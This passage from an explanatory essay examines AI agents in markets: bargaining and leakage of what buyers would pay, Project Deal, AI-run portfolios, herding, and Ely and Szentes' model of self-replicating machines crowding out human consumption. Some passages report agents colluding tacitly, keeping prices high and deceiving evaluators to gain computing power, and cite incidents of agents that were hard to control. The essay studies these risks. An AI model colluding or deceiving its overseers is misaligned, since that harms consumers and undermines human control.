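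The agents also accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time, which gave the fastest business an advantage of 10 to 30 times over slower ones. In such a market, a business would gain more from answering faster than from improving its food or cutting its prices, so customers would lose much of the benefit of competition even if no seller colluded. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a related result by Affonso, in which platforms and sellers learn to exploit the biases of shopping agents without any agreement between them.

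Bansal and colleagues count only the customers' benefit, so their figures combine two kinds of harm: overpaying for the right meal, which transfers money to the restaurant, and buying the wrong meal, which loses some of the benefit altogether. The market was also static, with invented customers and agents that didn't learn from one purchase to the next. A real marketplace could probably solve much of the first-offer problem by holding offers until several had arrived.

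### What a buyer's agent gives away

In the headphones example, Leila's agent served her badly because it didn't know that she wore glasses. She could tell it more about herself, but then the seller may learn more about her too. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) had an AI agent shop for headphones by talking to a seller's agent. In half of the 720 conversations, the buying agent had a description of its customer, such as a graduate student or a serious audiophile, but no budget. In the other half, it had only a budget and was told to keep it secret. The researchers assumed that the six types of customer would be willing to pay between $50 and $500. A third agent then read each conversation and estimated the most that the customer would pay.

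With descriptions, the estimates rose by a dollar for every extra dollar the customer was supposedly willing to pay, compared with only 21 cents with secret budgets. The estimates with descriptions averaged $88 for the $50 student and $510 for the $500 audiophile. They still rose by 93 cents per dollar after Alavi and Nozari deleted everything that identified the customer from the conversations, including jobs, hobbies and possessions. The student's agent revealed her budget by worrying about a $40 difference in price, and the audiophile's agent did so by asking about technical details and not objecting to a price of $399.99. Telling an agent to be discreet can't prevent this, because it reveals the information by shopping as its customer would.

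A seller with such estimates could charge each customer close to the most they would pay. The total gain from trade might grow, since the student could get a pair at a price she can afford, but buyers would keep very little of it. The seller's agent in the experiment didn't try this because its prices were fixed, apart from discounts of up to 10%. Claude Haiku 4.5 played every role, which may have made the buyer easier to read, and the researchers assumed the amounts that customers would pay. Individual estimates were also rough, with only 58% within 25% of the target. Competition would limit the damage if buyers' agents compared prices, because a customer quoted $500 could then buy the same pair elsewhere for less.

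### Stronger and weaker agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how 69 volunteers in the company's San Francisco office let AI agents trade their belongings in December 2025. Claude interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, and each got $100 to spend. The agents then posted offers and haggled without consulting the volunteers again. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and afterwards the employees met to exchange the goods.

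Anthropic ran four versions of this market in parallel, only one of which counted. In that version and one other, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead. For the same item, Opus on average got $2.68 more than Haiku when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying, gaps of 12% to 13% on an average price of $20.05. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each.

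Most of this concerns how the gains from trade are divided. The four markets produced 782 deals in total, and the three that didn't count averaged 199 each, so the weaker agents did not obviously reduce the amount of trade. A better example of a smaller total gain is the employee whose agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned, in a market where every agent was Opus.

People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. Participants rated the fairness of Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. That split could easily be chance, but the group is also too small to rule out a real preference. Participants answered after seeing their results from all four markets, whereas a real customer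 would see results from only one and would find a bad deal even harder to recognise.

These results may not apply widely, because the participants were volunteers from one AI company trading with colleagues, and both models came from the same developer. Anthropic calls the project a pilot. The price estimates use only completed deals, and may overstate the advantage if Opus was better at finding good opportunities. On the other hand, a company selling to the public has more reason than a colleague to exploit an advantage, and could afford a much better agent than most of its customers can.

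### Delegating to a tougher bargainer

A bargaining agent's incentives matter as well as its skill. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in 1960 that a person can gain by delegating to someone with different incentives. Hadfield and Koh explain that the best choice is often an agent who is less desperate to reach a deal.

Suppose a woman would sell her piano for as little as £400, and a buyer would pay up to £1,000. A sale creates a gain of £600. If their agents meet halfway, the price is £700 and each side gains £300. Now suppose she gives her agent a rule she can't change later, to refuse anything under £850. If the agents meet halfway between that and the buyer's limit, the price is £925. She gains £525 and the buyer gains £75, so he is still better off buying. But he could likewise have told his agent never to pay more than £550. If they both do this, the agents can't agree on a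 price and the £600 gain is lost.

Neither side wants to pick the tough agent if the other already has. But if they choose at the same time and neither can predict the other's choice, the balanced strategy in this game is for each to pick the tough agent three times out of four. More than half of the sales then fail, and each side gains £131 on average instead of £300.

People can hire stubborn negotiators, but there are limits to how stubborn a human will be. A human negotiator may want the commission, get tired, or phone the client when talks stall. Hadfield and Koh expect fewer such limits with AI agents because designers can choose the agents' preferences quite freely. They describe a "preference selection game", in which people first choose their agents' preferences and the agents then bargain. The danger is that each side keeps choosing tougher agents, which destroys the gains from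 trade.

Project Deal's results are somewhat reassuring. Participants who asked for aggressive bargaining did not sell significantly more often or pay significantly less, and their higher selling prices came almost entirely from higher asking prices. But this was not a real test of Schelling's idea, because participants asked Claude to haggle hard rather than giving it a limit that nobody could change. Agents might also avoid the race by reading each other's code before they bargain. Hadfield and Koh cite work showing that such programs can cooperate even if they meet only once. A piano buyer's agent could then offer a fair split only to agents built to do the same, although sellers could also use this technique to enforce a cartel.

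If good agents cost more, the gaps in Project Deal would tend to favour people who are already rich. Giving everyone the same agent would close those gaps, but the piano sale would still fail because both agents would be equally tough.

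## Investing: when AI agents decide where capital goes

Investors determine what there will be to buy in ten years, while buyers and sellers bargain mostly over goods that already exist. Few people make investment decisions for themselves. Other people make the series of choices that determines whether the pension savings of the nurse from the first section help build a clinic or a data centre, and AI agents can now make some of those choices.

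### From a pension contribution to a new building

The trustees of the nurse's fund write an investment policy statement, which sets the fund's target return, the risk it may take and the kinds of asset it may buy. A manager, or the manager's AI agent, then chooses a portfolio that fits the statement. Buying a company's shares pushes their price up a little, and selling them pushes it down.

The company gets no money from most of these trades, because the fund buys the shares from other investors. But the share price affects the company's cost of capital, which is the return investors demand for financing it. Suppose a company that runs care homes pays out £5 a share every year, and investors expect this to continue indefinitely. At a price of £100, they accept a return of 5%. If AI agents sell until the price falls to £71, buyers can get 7%, and the company has to offer about as much to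 anyone who finances a new project. The company plans a home that would cost £10 million and earn £600,000 a year. It would build the home if investors accepted 5%, because the income would be worth £12 million. At 7%, the income is worth only £8.6 million, so the company drops the plan because of sales by agents that never considered whether local people needed a care home.

The link is usually weaker than this. Companies fund much of their investment from profits, and one fund's trades barely move a price because other investors buy whatever looks cheap. Agents change what gets built mainly when many of them make similar investments, or when a few control very large sums. Investment in one industry can also raise the cost of capital in others. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), investment in AI may be adding to upward pressure on global real interest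 rates (rates after inflation). If so, a care company with no connection to AI pays more for its loans because other firms are building data centres.

The chain between savers and buildings was long even before AI. An index fund buys the companies on a published list, usually in proportion to their market value, so nobody at the fund considers whether each company deserves the money. When the publisher adds a company, funds that follow the list have to buy its shares. The nurse's savings may pass through trustees, a consultant, a manager and a list without anybody asking what her town needs. Index funds have still served savers well, because they charge low fees and because other investors study companies and keep prices roughly sensible. An AI agent that studied companies might even restore some of the judgement that index funds removed.

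### A portfolio chosen by 44 agents

Ang, Azimbayev and Kim (2026), in *The Self-Driving Portfolio*, describe a system that does most of the analytical work of a large investor such as a pension fund. All three co-founded Altbridge, a firm in this business, so they have an interest in the idea. People write the policy statement, and 44 AI agents do the rest:

1. One agent judges whether the economy is expanding, late in its cycle, in recession or recovering.
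2. A separate agent for each of 18 kinds of asset, such as American growth shares or gold, estimates its return and risk. Another agent estimates how the assets move together.
3. Twenty-one agents each build a portfolio by a different method. They review each other's work and vote on it, and the five with the highest rankings revise their proposals.
4. A chief investment agent combines the portfolios and writes a memo explaining the result to the fund's board, which can approve or reject it.

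One of the 21 agents has the sole job of building the portfolio that differs most from the others, within limits. In a run from March 2026, 18 agents ranked it last, but the chief investment agent still gave it a weight of 2.7%. In the same run, the agent for American growth shares cut its estimate of their yearly return from 8.2% to 6.2% because they were expensive. The final portfolio had 45% in shares, compared with 60% in a conventional mix of shares and bonds.

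Ang and colleagues don't present this as evidence that agents invest better than people. From 1996 to 2026, the portfolio's worst loss would have been 25.6%, compared with 34.3% for the conventional mix, but they say this is mostly because it held fewer shares. They also explain that no test on past data can be free of hindsight, because a language model asked to invest as if it were 2007 has already read about what happened in 2008.

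The agents in this example divide the money among 18 kinds of asset, not among individual companies. The investor buys these assets through exchange-traded funds, and most such funds follow an index. So the agents might decide how much goes into American shares, while the index determines which American companies get it. Letting agents divide the money therefore adds to the delegation already involved in using index funds.

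People control the portfolio largely through the policy statement and the memo. The agents can buy only assets on the permitted list and can't stray too far from the conventional mix. They may miss other targets if they explain why, as they did in March, when the portfolio took less risk than the statement's target. Another agent compares past forecasts with results and rewrites the other agents' instructions and code. People must approve its larger changes, and it can't alter the policy statement.

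A board could still approve memo after memo without examining them, much as pilots can lose track of what an autopilot is doing. Ang and colleagues suggest requiring the board to record how it responds to every departure from the targets. That would help with anything the policy statement covers. But the statement in their example covers only permitted assets, return and risk, so the board would not learn from the memos that an investment was about to close the nurse's hospital. Trustees could add such concerns to the statement, and agents could probably apply them more consistently than a human team. This would give the nurse more influence over what gets built than she has today only if someone asked for her views.

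### How far delegation has gone

At the end of 2026, people still seem to make most large investment decisions. Angelo Calvello, who tracks managers using new technology, reports in Institutional Investor's *Eighteen Months ago, I Wrote About How AI Agents Could Be Used* that most managers who claim to use agents use them to run their offices more efficiently, not to invest autonomously. He describes one exception, the Swiss firm Smart Wealth, which he advises without pay. Its technology goes back to a system that helped manage an industrial company's pension fund in the 2000s, so autonomous investing is older than language models.

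Surveys differ widely on how many financial firms use AI agents. According to Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services*, a law firm's summary of a global survey, more than half are experimenting with agents and about 21% have gone beyond pilots. CIO Dive cites an industry group's finding that 62% have deployed agents and that nearly all of those firms give them some autonomy. *An agentic bank?* (Alexander and Xiao, 2026) recommends treating such figures with caution because firms have no agreed definition of an agent. Many of these agents also aren't used for investing. The Standard's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) lists fraud detection, customer service and back-office work as current uses.

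Some large firms have brought AI agents closer to investment decisions. Man Group, a hedge fund manager, has a system called AlphaGPT that generates trading ideas, writes the code for them and tests them on past data, according to the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers. BlackRock's Aladdin platform runs risk analysis and rebalancing for more than $21 trillion in assets. If BlackRock built agents into Aladdin, they could influence how that money is invested, but the figure doesn't show that software chooses the investments today.

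Traders disagree about how much of their work AI will take over. In *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026), traders expect the risk of rogue agents and the value of personal relationships to keep them in work for a while. In *AI could shrink trader roles*, one senior manager wonders whether a firm might soon prefer eight agents, an AI engineer and a risk manager to ten traders. Bond traders at several large asset managers told a conference that their obligations to clients must limit how far they automate (Barnes, 2026, *Buy-side traders say AI’s promise is tempered by fiduciary responsibility*).

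Private investors may be less cautious. *People Are Using AI Agents to Manage Their Investments* (Small, 2026) describes agents that manage real money. According to *AI Is Now a Financial Stability Problem*, by the blogger elmerdata, eight members of the US Congress sent the Securities and Exchange Commission 13 questions in June 2026 about people who hand their brokerage accounts to agents. In Britain, Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) gives examples of agents that move idle cash into better accounts or adjust a portfolio when markets swing.

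Regulators have become more worried about AI in financial markets. In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, saw no current systemic risk from it (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By November 2026 he was warning that trading agents could collude, amplify price swings and make it harder for others to trade (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). His warning is about what agents could do, so it is compatible with his earlier view. But later that month the Bank also cited recent incidents that showed how hard it is to control agents, singly and in groups. Its deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, thinks it unrealistic to have a person approve everything an agent does (FStech, *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*).

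### Does every return depend on a human customer?

There is a good argument that investment must keep serving people no matter who decides on it. A data centre is a good investment only if somebody pays for its computing. If the customer is a robot factory, the factory needs a customer too, perhaps a delivery company that earns money by bringing people coffee. Any such chain should end in final demand, meaning spending on goods for their own sake. An AI agent that financed machines whose output nobody wanted would lose its principal's money and have less to invest next year, so even an agent indifferent to people would have to serve them.

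Scott Alexander used similar reasoning when he doubted that a closed loop of machines would arise except by accident. Financial markets provide some support for this reasoning. The Bank of England reports that investors' expectations of AI companies' earnings have swung repeatedly, and it attributes part of the volatility in asset prices to doubts about whether AI investment will pay off. Investors would have little reason to react like this if they didn't care whether customers would eventually pay.

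But they may have to wait a long time to find out. Suppose a chip maker invests £1 billion in an AI company, which spends it all on the chip maker's chips. The chip maker reports £1 billion in sales, although neither company has received anything from an outside customer. The Bank of England considers the financing of AI investment increasingly "complex, circular and opaque". Such a loop doesn't refute the argument, because both companies lose if customers never come. But investors can keep financing the wrong things for years before those losses appear.

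The argument also doesn't show that the last buyer in the chain must be a household. It could be a government that wants surveillance drones for its own use. A government that taxes workers needs them to have incomes, but one that taxed automated companies instead could support a whole industry that sold nothing to the public. Its purchases would serve people only to the extent that people controlled the government.

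Firms that buy in order to grow are a harder case. A mining company buys trucks to dig more ore, and sells the ore to the company that makes the trucks. Each company's purchases are the other's income. Both can report profits as long as they keep growing, even if no household buys anything from either. National accountants would count the new trucks as final goods, so GDP would rise too.

Whether this can last depends on what the owners want. People who own mining shares to pay for their retirement will eventually want dividends, and the company can pay them only if the trucks help to produce something that people will buy. If the company kept postponing dividends, these owners would sell. But some owners never need to consume anything, so a larger mine is enough of a return for them. A foundation may exist to enlarge its endowment, for example, or somebody may give an AI agent a standing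 instruction to maximise the value of an account.

A few of them would make little difference, because they would still have to trade with companies that served consumers. If they held most of the capital, they could trade mainly with each other. The tie between investment and human wants therefore depends on owners who want to consume and can make the companies and agents below them pay out, not on markets alone. Whether owners can do this depends partly on how well property rights hold up.

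### When does investment pay people back?

A low level of consumption is not in itself a sign that people have lost out, because heavy investment can make them much richer later. In a simple model of a fully automated economy, each unit of capital produces 0.3 units of output a year, and 5% of the capital wears out. If the economy invests a share s of its output, it grows at a rate of

0.3s − 0.05.

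Investing 30% of output gives growth of 4% a year, and investing 90% gives 22%. Starting from an output of 100, people consume 70 in the first case and 10 in the second. Consumption in the second case overtakes after about 11 years if growth is continuous (10e^(0.22t) = 70e^(0.04t), so t = ln 7 / 0.18), or about 12 years if growth is added once a year. With continuous growth, total consumption since the start catches up after about 16 years, which is too late for some of the people who consumed less at first.

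Now suppose that AI agents run the economy under a slightly different rule. They give people 10 units a year and invest everything else.

| Rule | Output, then consumption, at the start | After 3 years | After 11 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invest 30% | 100, 70 | 113, 79 | 155, 109 |
| Invest 90% | 100, 10 | 193, 19 | 1,125, 112 |
| Invest everything above 10 | 100, 10 | 198, 10 | 1,389, 10 |

The two rules with heavy investment begin identically. After three years their outputs are still within 3% of each other, so an economist who looked only at output and investment might not notice any difference. Under one rule, if the owners cut investment to 30% after 11 years, people's consumption would jump to 787, seven times what it would have been if they had invested 30% all along. Under the other, consumption would still be 10, even though the economy would be producing more.

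We therefore can't judge heavy investment without knowing whether the owners will ever release the output for consumption. For the same reason, consumption's share of GDP is a limited guide. The nurse's pension fund has to start paying her when she turns 67, whatever its agents would prefer to do with the money. Company shares have no date when payments must start, and neither does an instruction to maximise the value of an account. An owner can set one by asking an agent for a certain income from a certain year instead of the greatest possible wealth.

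The model overstates how fast such an economy could grow today because it assumes that the thousandth machine adds as much output as the first. In practice, there would be too few workers to operate the machines and too little land to put them on, so investing 90% of output indefinitely in an ordinary economy would mostly produce idle machines.

### Many investors, one mistake

An investor who misjudges care homes loses money to investors who judge them better, and the error does little damage to the supply of care homes. This protection depends on investors making different mistakes. Ang and colleagues think shared errors are probably the risk that would most concern a chief investment officer, because they can turn 21 investment methods into "a single hidden bet". Most of the methods are ordinary calculations that would give different results from one another whichever model ran them, so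 the danger arises when a language model has to use judgement, such as when deciding whether growth shares are too expensive.

In the forecasting experiments described earlier, agents running on the same model made such similar errors that 21 of their judgements would be worth less than two independent ones. Ang and colleagues recommend drawing agents from several model families, but models from different companies also tended to make similar errors, so this may help less than they hope.

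The researchers couldn't rule out a shared bias in their own system. In March the agents lowered their estimates most for the shares that looked most expensive, as a sensible investor might, but a general bias towards pessimism could have produced the same result. Telling the two apart would require running the agents on a period when shares were cheap, such as March 2020, to see whether their estimates became more optimistic. That test wouldn't be fair if the model's training data showed how quickly shares recovered that year.

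A system that favours consensus can also make investors' portfolios more alike. In the March run, the chief investment agent gave more weight to portfolios close to the average of all 21. It gave the most weight to the method that copies the market, although the other agents had ranked that method 19th. This caution makes sense for one fund, but if thousands of funds did the same with the same model, their portfolios would tend to converge.

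Similar portfolios matter most when prices fall. Suppose ten funds own shares in the same company, and each fund's agent sells once the price has dropped by a certain amount. If those amounts are 2%, 4%, 6% and so on up to 20%, a 3% fall makes one fund sell, and the other nine can buy. If all ten agents run on a model that sells after a 3% fall, all the funds sell at once and none is left to buy.

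American share prices collapsed in the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. Hadfield and Koh put the loss at about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, and think automated trading probably made it worse. Automated market makers, programs that stand ready to buy and sell, could bear less risk than the human dealers who traditionally did this job, so they couldn't absorb the wave of selling. Regulators now worry about a repeat with more capable agents. Breeden, of the Bank of England, fears that these agents could amplify volatility by reacting in unison (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank is simulating such herding. There is little evidence from real markets yet, because so few language-model agents make investment decisions.

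Human investors also herd. The Bank of England reports that many hedge funds borrow heavily to pursue similar strategies in government bonds, and that their selling helped raise French borrowing costs in 2026. AI agents could make herding worse if they are more alike than human managers, or reduce it if they are better at noticing when a trade has become crowded.

A shared mistake that lasts for years would probably distort what gets built more than a crash would. In the 2010 crash, prices recovered most of their losses within the same day, too quickly for many companies to cancel a factory. But if most agents wrongly considered care homes a poor investment, the homes' cost of capital would stay high and companies would build few of them. The mistake could persist because no sudden fall in prices would alert a regulator, and there would be few new homes whose profits could show the agents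 that they were wrong.

### Traders that learn to hold back

Prices guide investment well only if they reflect what investors know. Suppose a few traders discover that a share selling for £10 is worth £12. Each can profit by buying, but dealers who see heavy buying suspect the share is worth more and raise the price. If the traders compete, they buy heavily anyway, because each wants to profit before the others do, and the price soon gets close to £12. If they all held back, the price would rise slowly and they would make more money at the expense of the people selling to them. Meanwhile, the company's cost of capital would stay too high.

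Hadfield and Koh describe a 2024 study by Dou, Goldstein and Ji in which trading algorithms learned to hold back in a simulated market of roughly this kind. The algorithms never agreed to do so, and they could infer each other's trades only from price movements. Dou and colleagues attribute the result to what they call over-pruning, in which an algorithm stops using a strategy too early because of bad luck.

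Suppose cautious trading earns an algorithm £6 a round, while aggressive trading earns £10 on average but with large random swings. If the algorithm tries aggressive trading and happens to lose £20, it records aggression as a failure and goes back to caution. It never tries again, so it never learns that aggressive trading earns more on average. If it had gained £40 by chance, it would have continued and learned that the true average was £10. Because the algorithms correct overestimates of aggressive trading but not underestimates, they all drift towards caution over time.

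This is similar to the pricing programs that stop experimenting before they discover that undercutting is profitable. More experimentation might correct it, but an investor has little reason to fund it, because the cautious algorithms all make more money when none of them competes hard. Language models learn differently from the simple algorithms in the study and might not become overcautious in the same way, though they have kept prices high by other means when selling goods.

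### Prices, planning and very large firms

If AI can process so much information, perhaps an economy could do without investors and their prices. Economists argued about this long before computers had that ability. In 1920 Ludwig von Mises claimed that a socialist state couldn't invest rationally. If the state owned every mine, factory and railway, nobody would buy or sell them, so they would have no prices. A planner deciding whether to build a railway through a mountain or around it then couldn't tell whether the tunnel's extra labour and steel were worth more than the fuel it saved.

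Friedrich Hayek added in 1945 that nobody can gather all the relevant knowledge in one place. One person knows that a ship is about to sail half empty, and another knows that a machine is idle on Thursdays. Such facts change constantly, and people may not think them worth reporting. Prices let others act on them anyway. When a frost in Brazil raises the price of coffee, for example, coffee drinkers respond without hearing about the frost.

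Oskar Lange replied to Mises in the 1930s that planners could imitate a market by announcing prices, then raising them wherever there was a shortage and lowering them wherever there was a surplus. AI makes this reply more plausible. A large system could collect millions of reports a day and calculate how much one more tonne of steel would add to the success of the whole plan, and that figure would serve many of the purposes of a price.

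Large companies already plan internally, with managers moving staff and money by instruction. Hadfield and Koh review economists' reasons why one firm doesn't end up running everything: people communicate slowly, know more than they can put into words, and sometimes shirk. These limits may weaken with AI agents, which can exchange information almost instantly and which designers can try to build without any desire to shirk. In a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh, falling coordination costs can suddenly shift an economy from many specialised firms to a few that operate in a vast range of industries. Hadfield and Koh add that large firms don't necessarily have market power, and that market power doesn't necessarily harm consumers.

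A giant firm or a state with good enough AI might well overcome the calculation part of the problem. It would have more trouble with knowledge that doesn't exist until somebody makes a choice. Leila only learns that a pair of headphones hurts when she puts them on, and no amount of computing could have extracted that from her beforehand. A firm can get such knowledge by offering people alternatives and letting them refuse, but then it is using a market again. It can also check its internal figures against outside prices as long as rivals buy and sell the same things, but a firm that owned all the care homes, builders and land would lose that check.

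Better computing doesn't determine a plan's goals, either. Suppose a planner's scoring rule gives three points for each tonne of steel used in hospitals and two for each tonne used in data centres. The plan will send steel to hospitals first, as far as its other constraints allow. Swapping the two numbers would send it to data centres first, and the calculation would be just as correct. In a market, these weights depend on what people are able and willing to pay, so the rich have more influence than the poor. Whoever writes a plan's scoring rule chooses its weights, so the plan serves people only if the public can control that person or institution.

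Markets also have an advantage over a single planner, who has no rivals, because investors with bad judgement lose money to investors with better judgement. That advantage shrinks if most investors run on the same few models. If ten thousand funds all use a model that rates care homes as poor investments, they will allocate capital much as a single planner with that view would. In a market, someone who disagrees can still build a care home and profit from being right, provided they have the money and can afford to wait.

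## Machines that produce machines: selection against human consumption

The competition that punishes bad investors can also work against people. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) describes an economy in which machines that put slightly too much of their output into building more machines gradually replace the machines that serve people. This happens even though every firm maximises its profit and no machine wants to multiply.

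### Hardware, electricity and software

The economy has three goods: hardware, electricity and a consumption good that stands for everything people enjoy. The supply of electricity is fixed. Each firm runs one unit of hardware, which lasts one round of production, and decides how much electricity to give it. More electricity means more output, but each extra unit adds less than the one before. Each unit of output can become one unit of either new hardware or the consumption good.

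Each machine's software sets a parameter h. The machine turns the first h units of its output into new hardware and the rest into consumption goods. It copies its software onto all the hardware it makes, so those machines split their output in the same way. People can't rewrite the software, but they can always cut off the electricity.

Suppose a machine that gets e units of electricity produces 4e/(1 + e) units of output, and there are 100 units of electricity in total. People consume the most when there are 100 machines. Each machine then gets one unit of electricity and produces two units of output, one to replace itself and one for people, so total consumption is 100. With 90 or 110 machines, it would be about 99.5. The efficient software therefore has h = 1.

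### When buyers can read the software

Suppose an error gives a few machines h = 1.2. Each of these mutants makes 1.2 copies of itself and only 0.8 units of consumption goods.

If buyers can see exactly what the software does, each kind of machine can have its own price. In this example, an efficient machine and a unit of electricity each cost one unit of consumption goods, and the price of a mutant can fall to zero. A firm that ran a mutant would spend one unit of consumption goods on electricity and get back 0.8 units, plus some worthless machines. The firm does better to leave the mutant off, so the mutant produces no new machines. The same is true of any machine with h above 1, so the efficient outcome is stable.

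Transparency makes this protection possible but doesn't guarantee it. If buyers paid the same for mutants as for efficient machines, firms would earn as much from surplus hardware as from consumption goods. They would run the mutants at full power, and the mutants would spread. Ely and Szentes show that both sets of prices are consistent with market equilibrium.

If buyers know nothing about the software, all machines sell at the same price and get the same electricity. The number of mutants with h = 1.2 then grows by a factor of 1.2 every round. Starting from one machine in a million, they would be as numerous as the efficient ones after about 76 rounds, if nothing else changed.

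### When buyers see a noisy signal

Ely and Szentes think the realistic case lies in between. Buyers see how many copies the seller's machine made, plus a random error between −a and a. If a is 0.1, an efficient machine gives signals between 0.9 and 1.1. A machine with h = 1.01 gives signals between 0.91 and 1.11, so its signal nearly always falls within the efficient machine's range.

To be as hard on the mutants as possible, Ely and Szentes suppose that firms destroy all of a machine's offspring whenever it gives a signal that no efficient machine could give. The mutants then multiply each round by

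h × G(1 + a − h),

where G(x) is the probability that the error is below x. This is the number of copies times the chance of escaping detection. The effect of raising h slightly is

G(1 + a − h) − h × g(1 + a − h),

where g measures how common errors of a given size are. The first term is the gain from making more copies, and the second is the loss from more frequent detection. At h = 1 the gain is 1 and the loss is 0, because errors close to the maximum almost never occur. A machine with h just above 1 therefore outgrows the efficient machines, however small a is.

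The table evaluates both formulas at a = 0.1, with small errors the most common and larger ones steadily rarer, down to zero at the limits. A mutant that makes 1 + d copies then has a d²/(2a²) chance of detection.

| Extra copies | Chance of detection | Growth factor per round | Effect of raising h further |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.005% | 1.0009 | +0.90 |
| 0.5% | 0.125% | 1.0037 | +0.50 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 1.0050 | −0.02 |
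| 2% | 2% | 0.9996 | −1.06 |
| 5% | 12.5% | 0.919 | −4.4 |

If a mutant machine makes half as many excess copies, its advantage halves but its risk of detection falls to a quarter. The market therefore eliminates machines that make 5% too many copies but not those that make 1% too many, which double in number about every 140 rounds.

A signal ten times as accurate makes the invasion a hundred times slower. The most successful mutants then make only 0.01% too many copies and need about 14,000 rounds to double. That is too slow to worry about if a round lasts a year, but it is only about 19 months if a round lasts an hour.

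### Zero consumption

The main theorem is that, if buyers see the software imperfectly, machines produce only machines in the only stable equilibrium. In the example, 300 machines then share the same electricity, and each produces just one unit of output, which it uses to replace itself. Physical output has risen from 200 to 300, and human consumption has fallen from 100 to zero. People still own all the firms and electricity but earn nothing from them.

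Reintroducing a few efficient machines would not help. With so little electricity, each of them would also produce only one unit, which would go into replacing the machine. Machines with h = 0.9 would give people a little to consume, but their number would fall by 10% every round.

"Any opacity" slightly overstates this theorem, because the proof requires errors to become increasingly rare towards the limits of their range. If every error between −0.1 and 0.1 were equally likely, a mutant making 1% too many copies would face a 5% chance of detection, and firms could stop such mutants from spreading by destroying the ones they detected. But real measurement errors rarely stop so abruptly. If errors follow a bell curve, firms can never prove from a signal that a machine is a mutant.

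Ely and Szentes also don't trace how the economy would move from one equilibrium to the other. They show that small invasions upset the efficient outcome but not the bad one.

Hadfield and Koh call this a "stark failure of the first welfare theorem". The theorem's proof assumes that firms take every opportunity to increase profit, and the economy with no consumption does contain such an opportunity. Electricity is free there, so a firm with an efficient machine could run it at high power and sell people everything it produces beyond its one replacement. But no firm can seek out an efficient machine, because buyers can't tell it from the others. The theorem requires everything that matters to have its own price, but here useful and useless machines sell at the same price.

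### What the result depends on

The economist Tyler Cowen had asked for a formal model of this kind in April 2023, in the Marginal Revolution post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* When an early draft appeared that October, he welcomed it in another post there, *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, and suggested three changes.

He would first relax the assumption of constant returns to scale, under which doubling both hardware and electricity doubles output. If costs rose with scale, it would be harder for machines to keep multiplying, which would probably limit their eventual number. But this wouldn't obviously protect human consumption, because a mutant only has to outgrow the other machines, which face the same rising costs.

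Cowen also objected that people in the model have only one option, destroying the mutants they detect, when a well-designed contract might give machines a reason to behave. A contract wouldn't change what the machines in the model do, since their software fixes h regardless of payment. But the firms that sell them would respond if they had to compensate buyers for machines that made too many copies. Finally, Cowen suggested considering mutants that multiply at the expense of other machines instead of people. The mutants in the model already do this, and people lose because the displaced machines were the ones serving them.

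A more damaging objection is that buyers in the model ignore suspicious signals, treating 1.09 like 1.00 because an efficient machine could have given either. Suppose instead that firms scrapped every machine whose parent gave a signal above 1.08. In the example, this would destroy 2% of the efficient machines' offspring but 4.5% of the offspring of machines making 1% too many copies. The mutants' share would fall by 1.6% a round, and mutants of any other size would also decline. So a noisy signal can stop the invasion if people are willing to scrap some efficient machines. No firm would gain by doing this alone, since nearly all the machines it scrapped would be efficient.

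Inspection could be simpler still if mutants arose only from copying errors. A firm can compare the software on a new machine with an approved original, bit by bit, and find the smallest error without understanding the code. A developer who found a fault could also correct every copy with an update. Neither remedy works if the original has a fault that nobody has noticed. For example, a newly trained system for running factories might favour hardware by 1%, and every copy would pass the comparison because it matched the original.

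The assumption that machines pass on their own software is also doubtful. A computer chip factory doesn't install its control software on the chips it makes, and customers decide what the chips run. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026), AI systems can design successors quite unlike themselves, while people decide which successors get computing power. Success at obtaining that power doesn't have to increase over the generations, but it does rise to the highest level the systems can reach if that level is limited and every system has at least some minimum chance of starting a line of copies of itself. So selection still requires some inheritance, but it can be much looser than Ely and Szentes assume.

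Harris also shows that if deceiving the evaluators gets a system more computing power, selection favours deception as well as ability. Deceptive machines would be harder to stop than the mutants in Ely and Szentes's economy, where the signals are honest and mutants survive only because those signals are imprecise.

Consumers in the model are completely passive. Once the electricity earned them nothing, they could switch it off without losing income and restart with efficient machines. One household can't do this alone, but a government could, if people noticed the problem and still controlled the government.

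### Breeding and wild selection

Ely and Szentes distinguish their argument from that of Hendrycks (2023), who expects competition between companies to produce selfish AI systems. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet the only three conditions natural selection needs: individuals differ, some leave more copies than others, and the copies inherit the differences.

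In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich reply that dogs also meet the conditions for evolution by selection, yet people have bred many of them to be gentle and obedient, often by killing the aggressive ones. The outcome therefore depends on who controls reproduction and what they want. People currently decide which AI systems to release or abandon, and they have good reason to reject dangerous ones. Boudry and Friederich note that airlines became safer under fierce competition because passengers cared about safety. They accept that breeding doesn't guarantee safety, since people also breed fighting dogs, and that AI systems that reproduced without human control could be a grave danger.

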